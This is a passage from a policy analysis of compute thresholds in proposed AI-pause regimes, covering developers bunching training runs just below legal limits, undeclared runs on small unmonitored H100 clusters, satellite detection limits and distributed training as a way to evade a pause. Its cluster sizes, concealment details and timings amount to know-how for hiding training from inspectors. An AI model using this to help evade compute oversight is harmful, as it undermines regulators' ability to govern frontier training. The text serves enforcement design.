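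Bunching at 10^22 would do little direct harm. Scher and colleagues regard models of that size as innocuous so far, and a run there uses a hundredth of the compute the limit allows, so no ordinary recount would make it illegal. Bunching would matter more under *Keep the Future Human*, where the band starts at 10^25. Its appendix also offers relief from strict liability to models below a second threshold, set at least ten times lower than the cap, which would give developers another place to bunch, at 10^26 or below. Duties that increase gradually give developers less reason to stop at any particular number.

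### Runs that nobody declares

The lower part of MIRI's band is hard to enforce outside monitored facilities. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s needs only a week or two to reach 10^22 FLOP. Its owner would be legally required to declare the run, but no inspector would be watching the chips. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. The same cluster would take about five months at half speed to reach 10^23 FLOP. That gives whistleblowers and investigators more time, which is another reason to concentrate inspections above that point.

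Larger hidden clusters are a greater danger. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find unconcealed facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more, but detection gets much worse below that size. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would cross the whole band, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, in about three days.

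An evader could also link many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that simulations of this tactic led the group to tighten its definition of a monitored cluster. The definition now covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if its chips are slow. MIRI estimates that with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. Tens of thousands of sites would need technicians, any of whom might report the operation, and inspectors who found one site might trace its connections to the rest.
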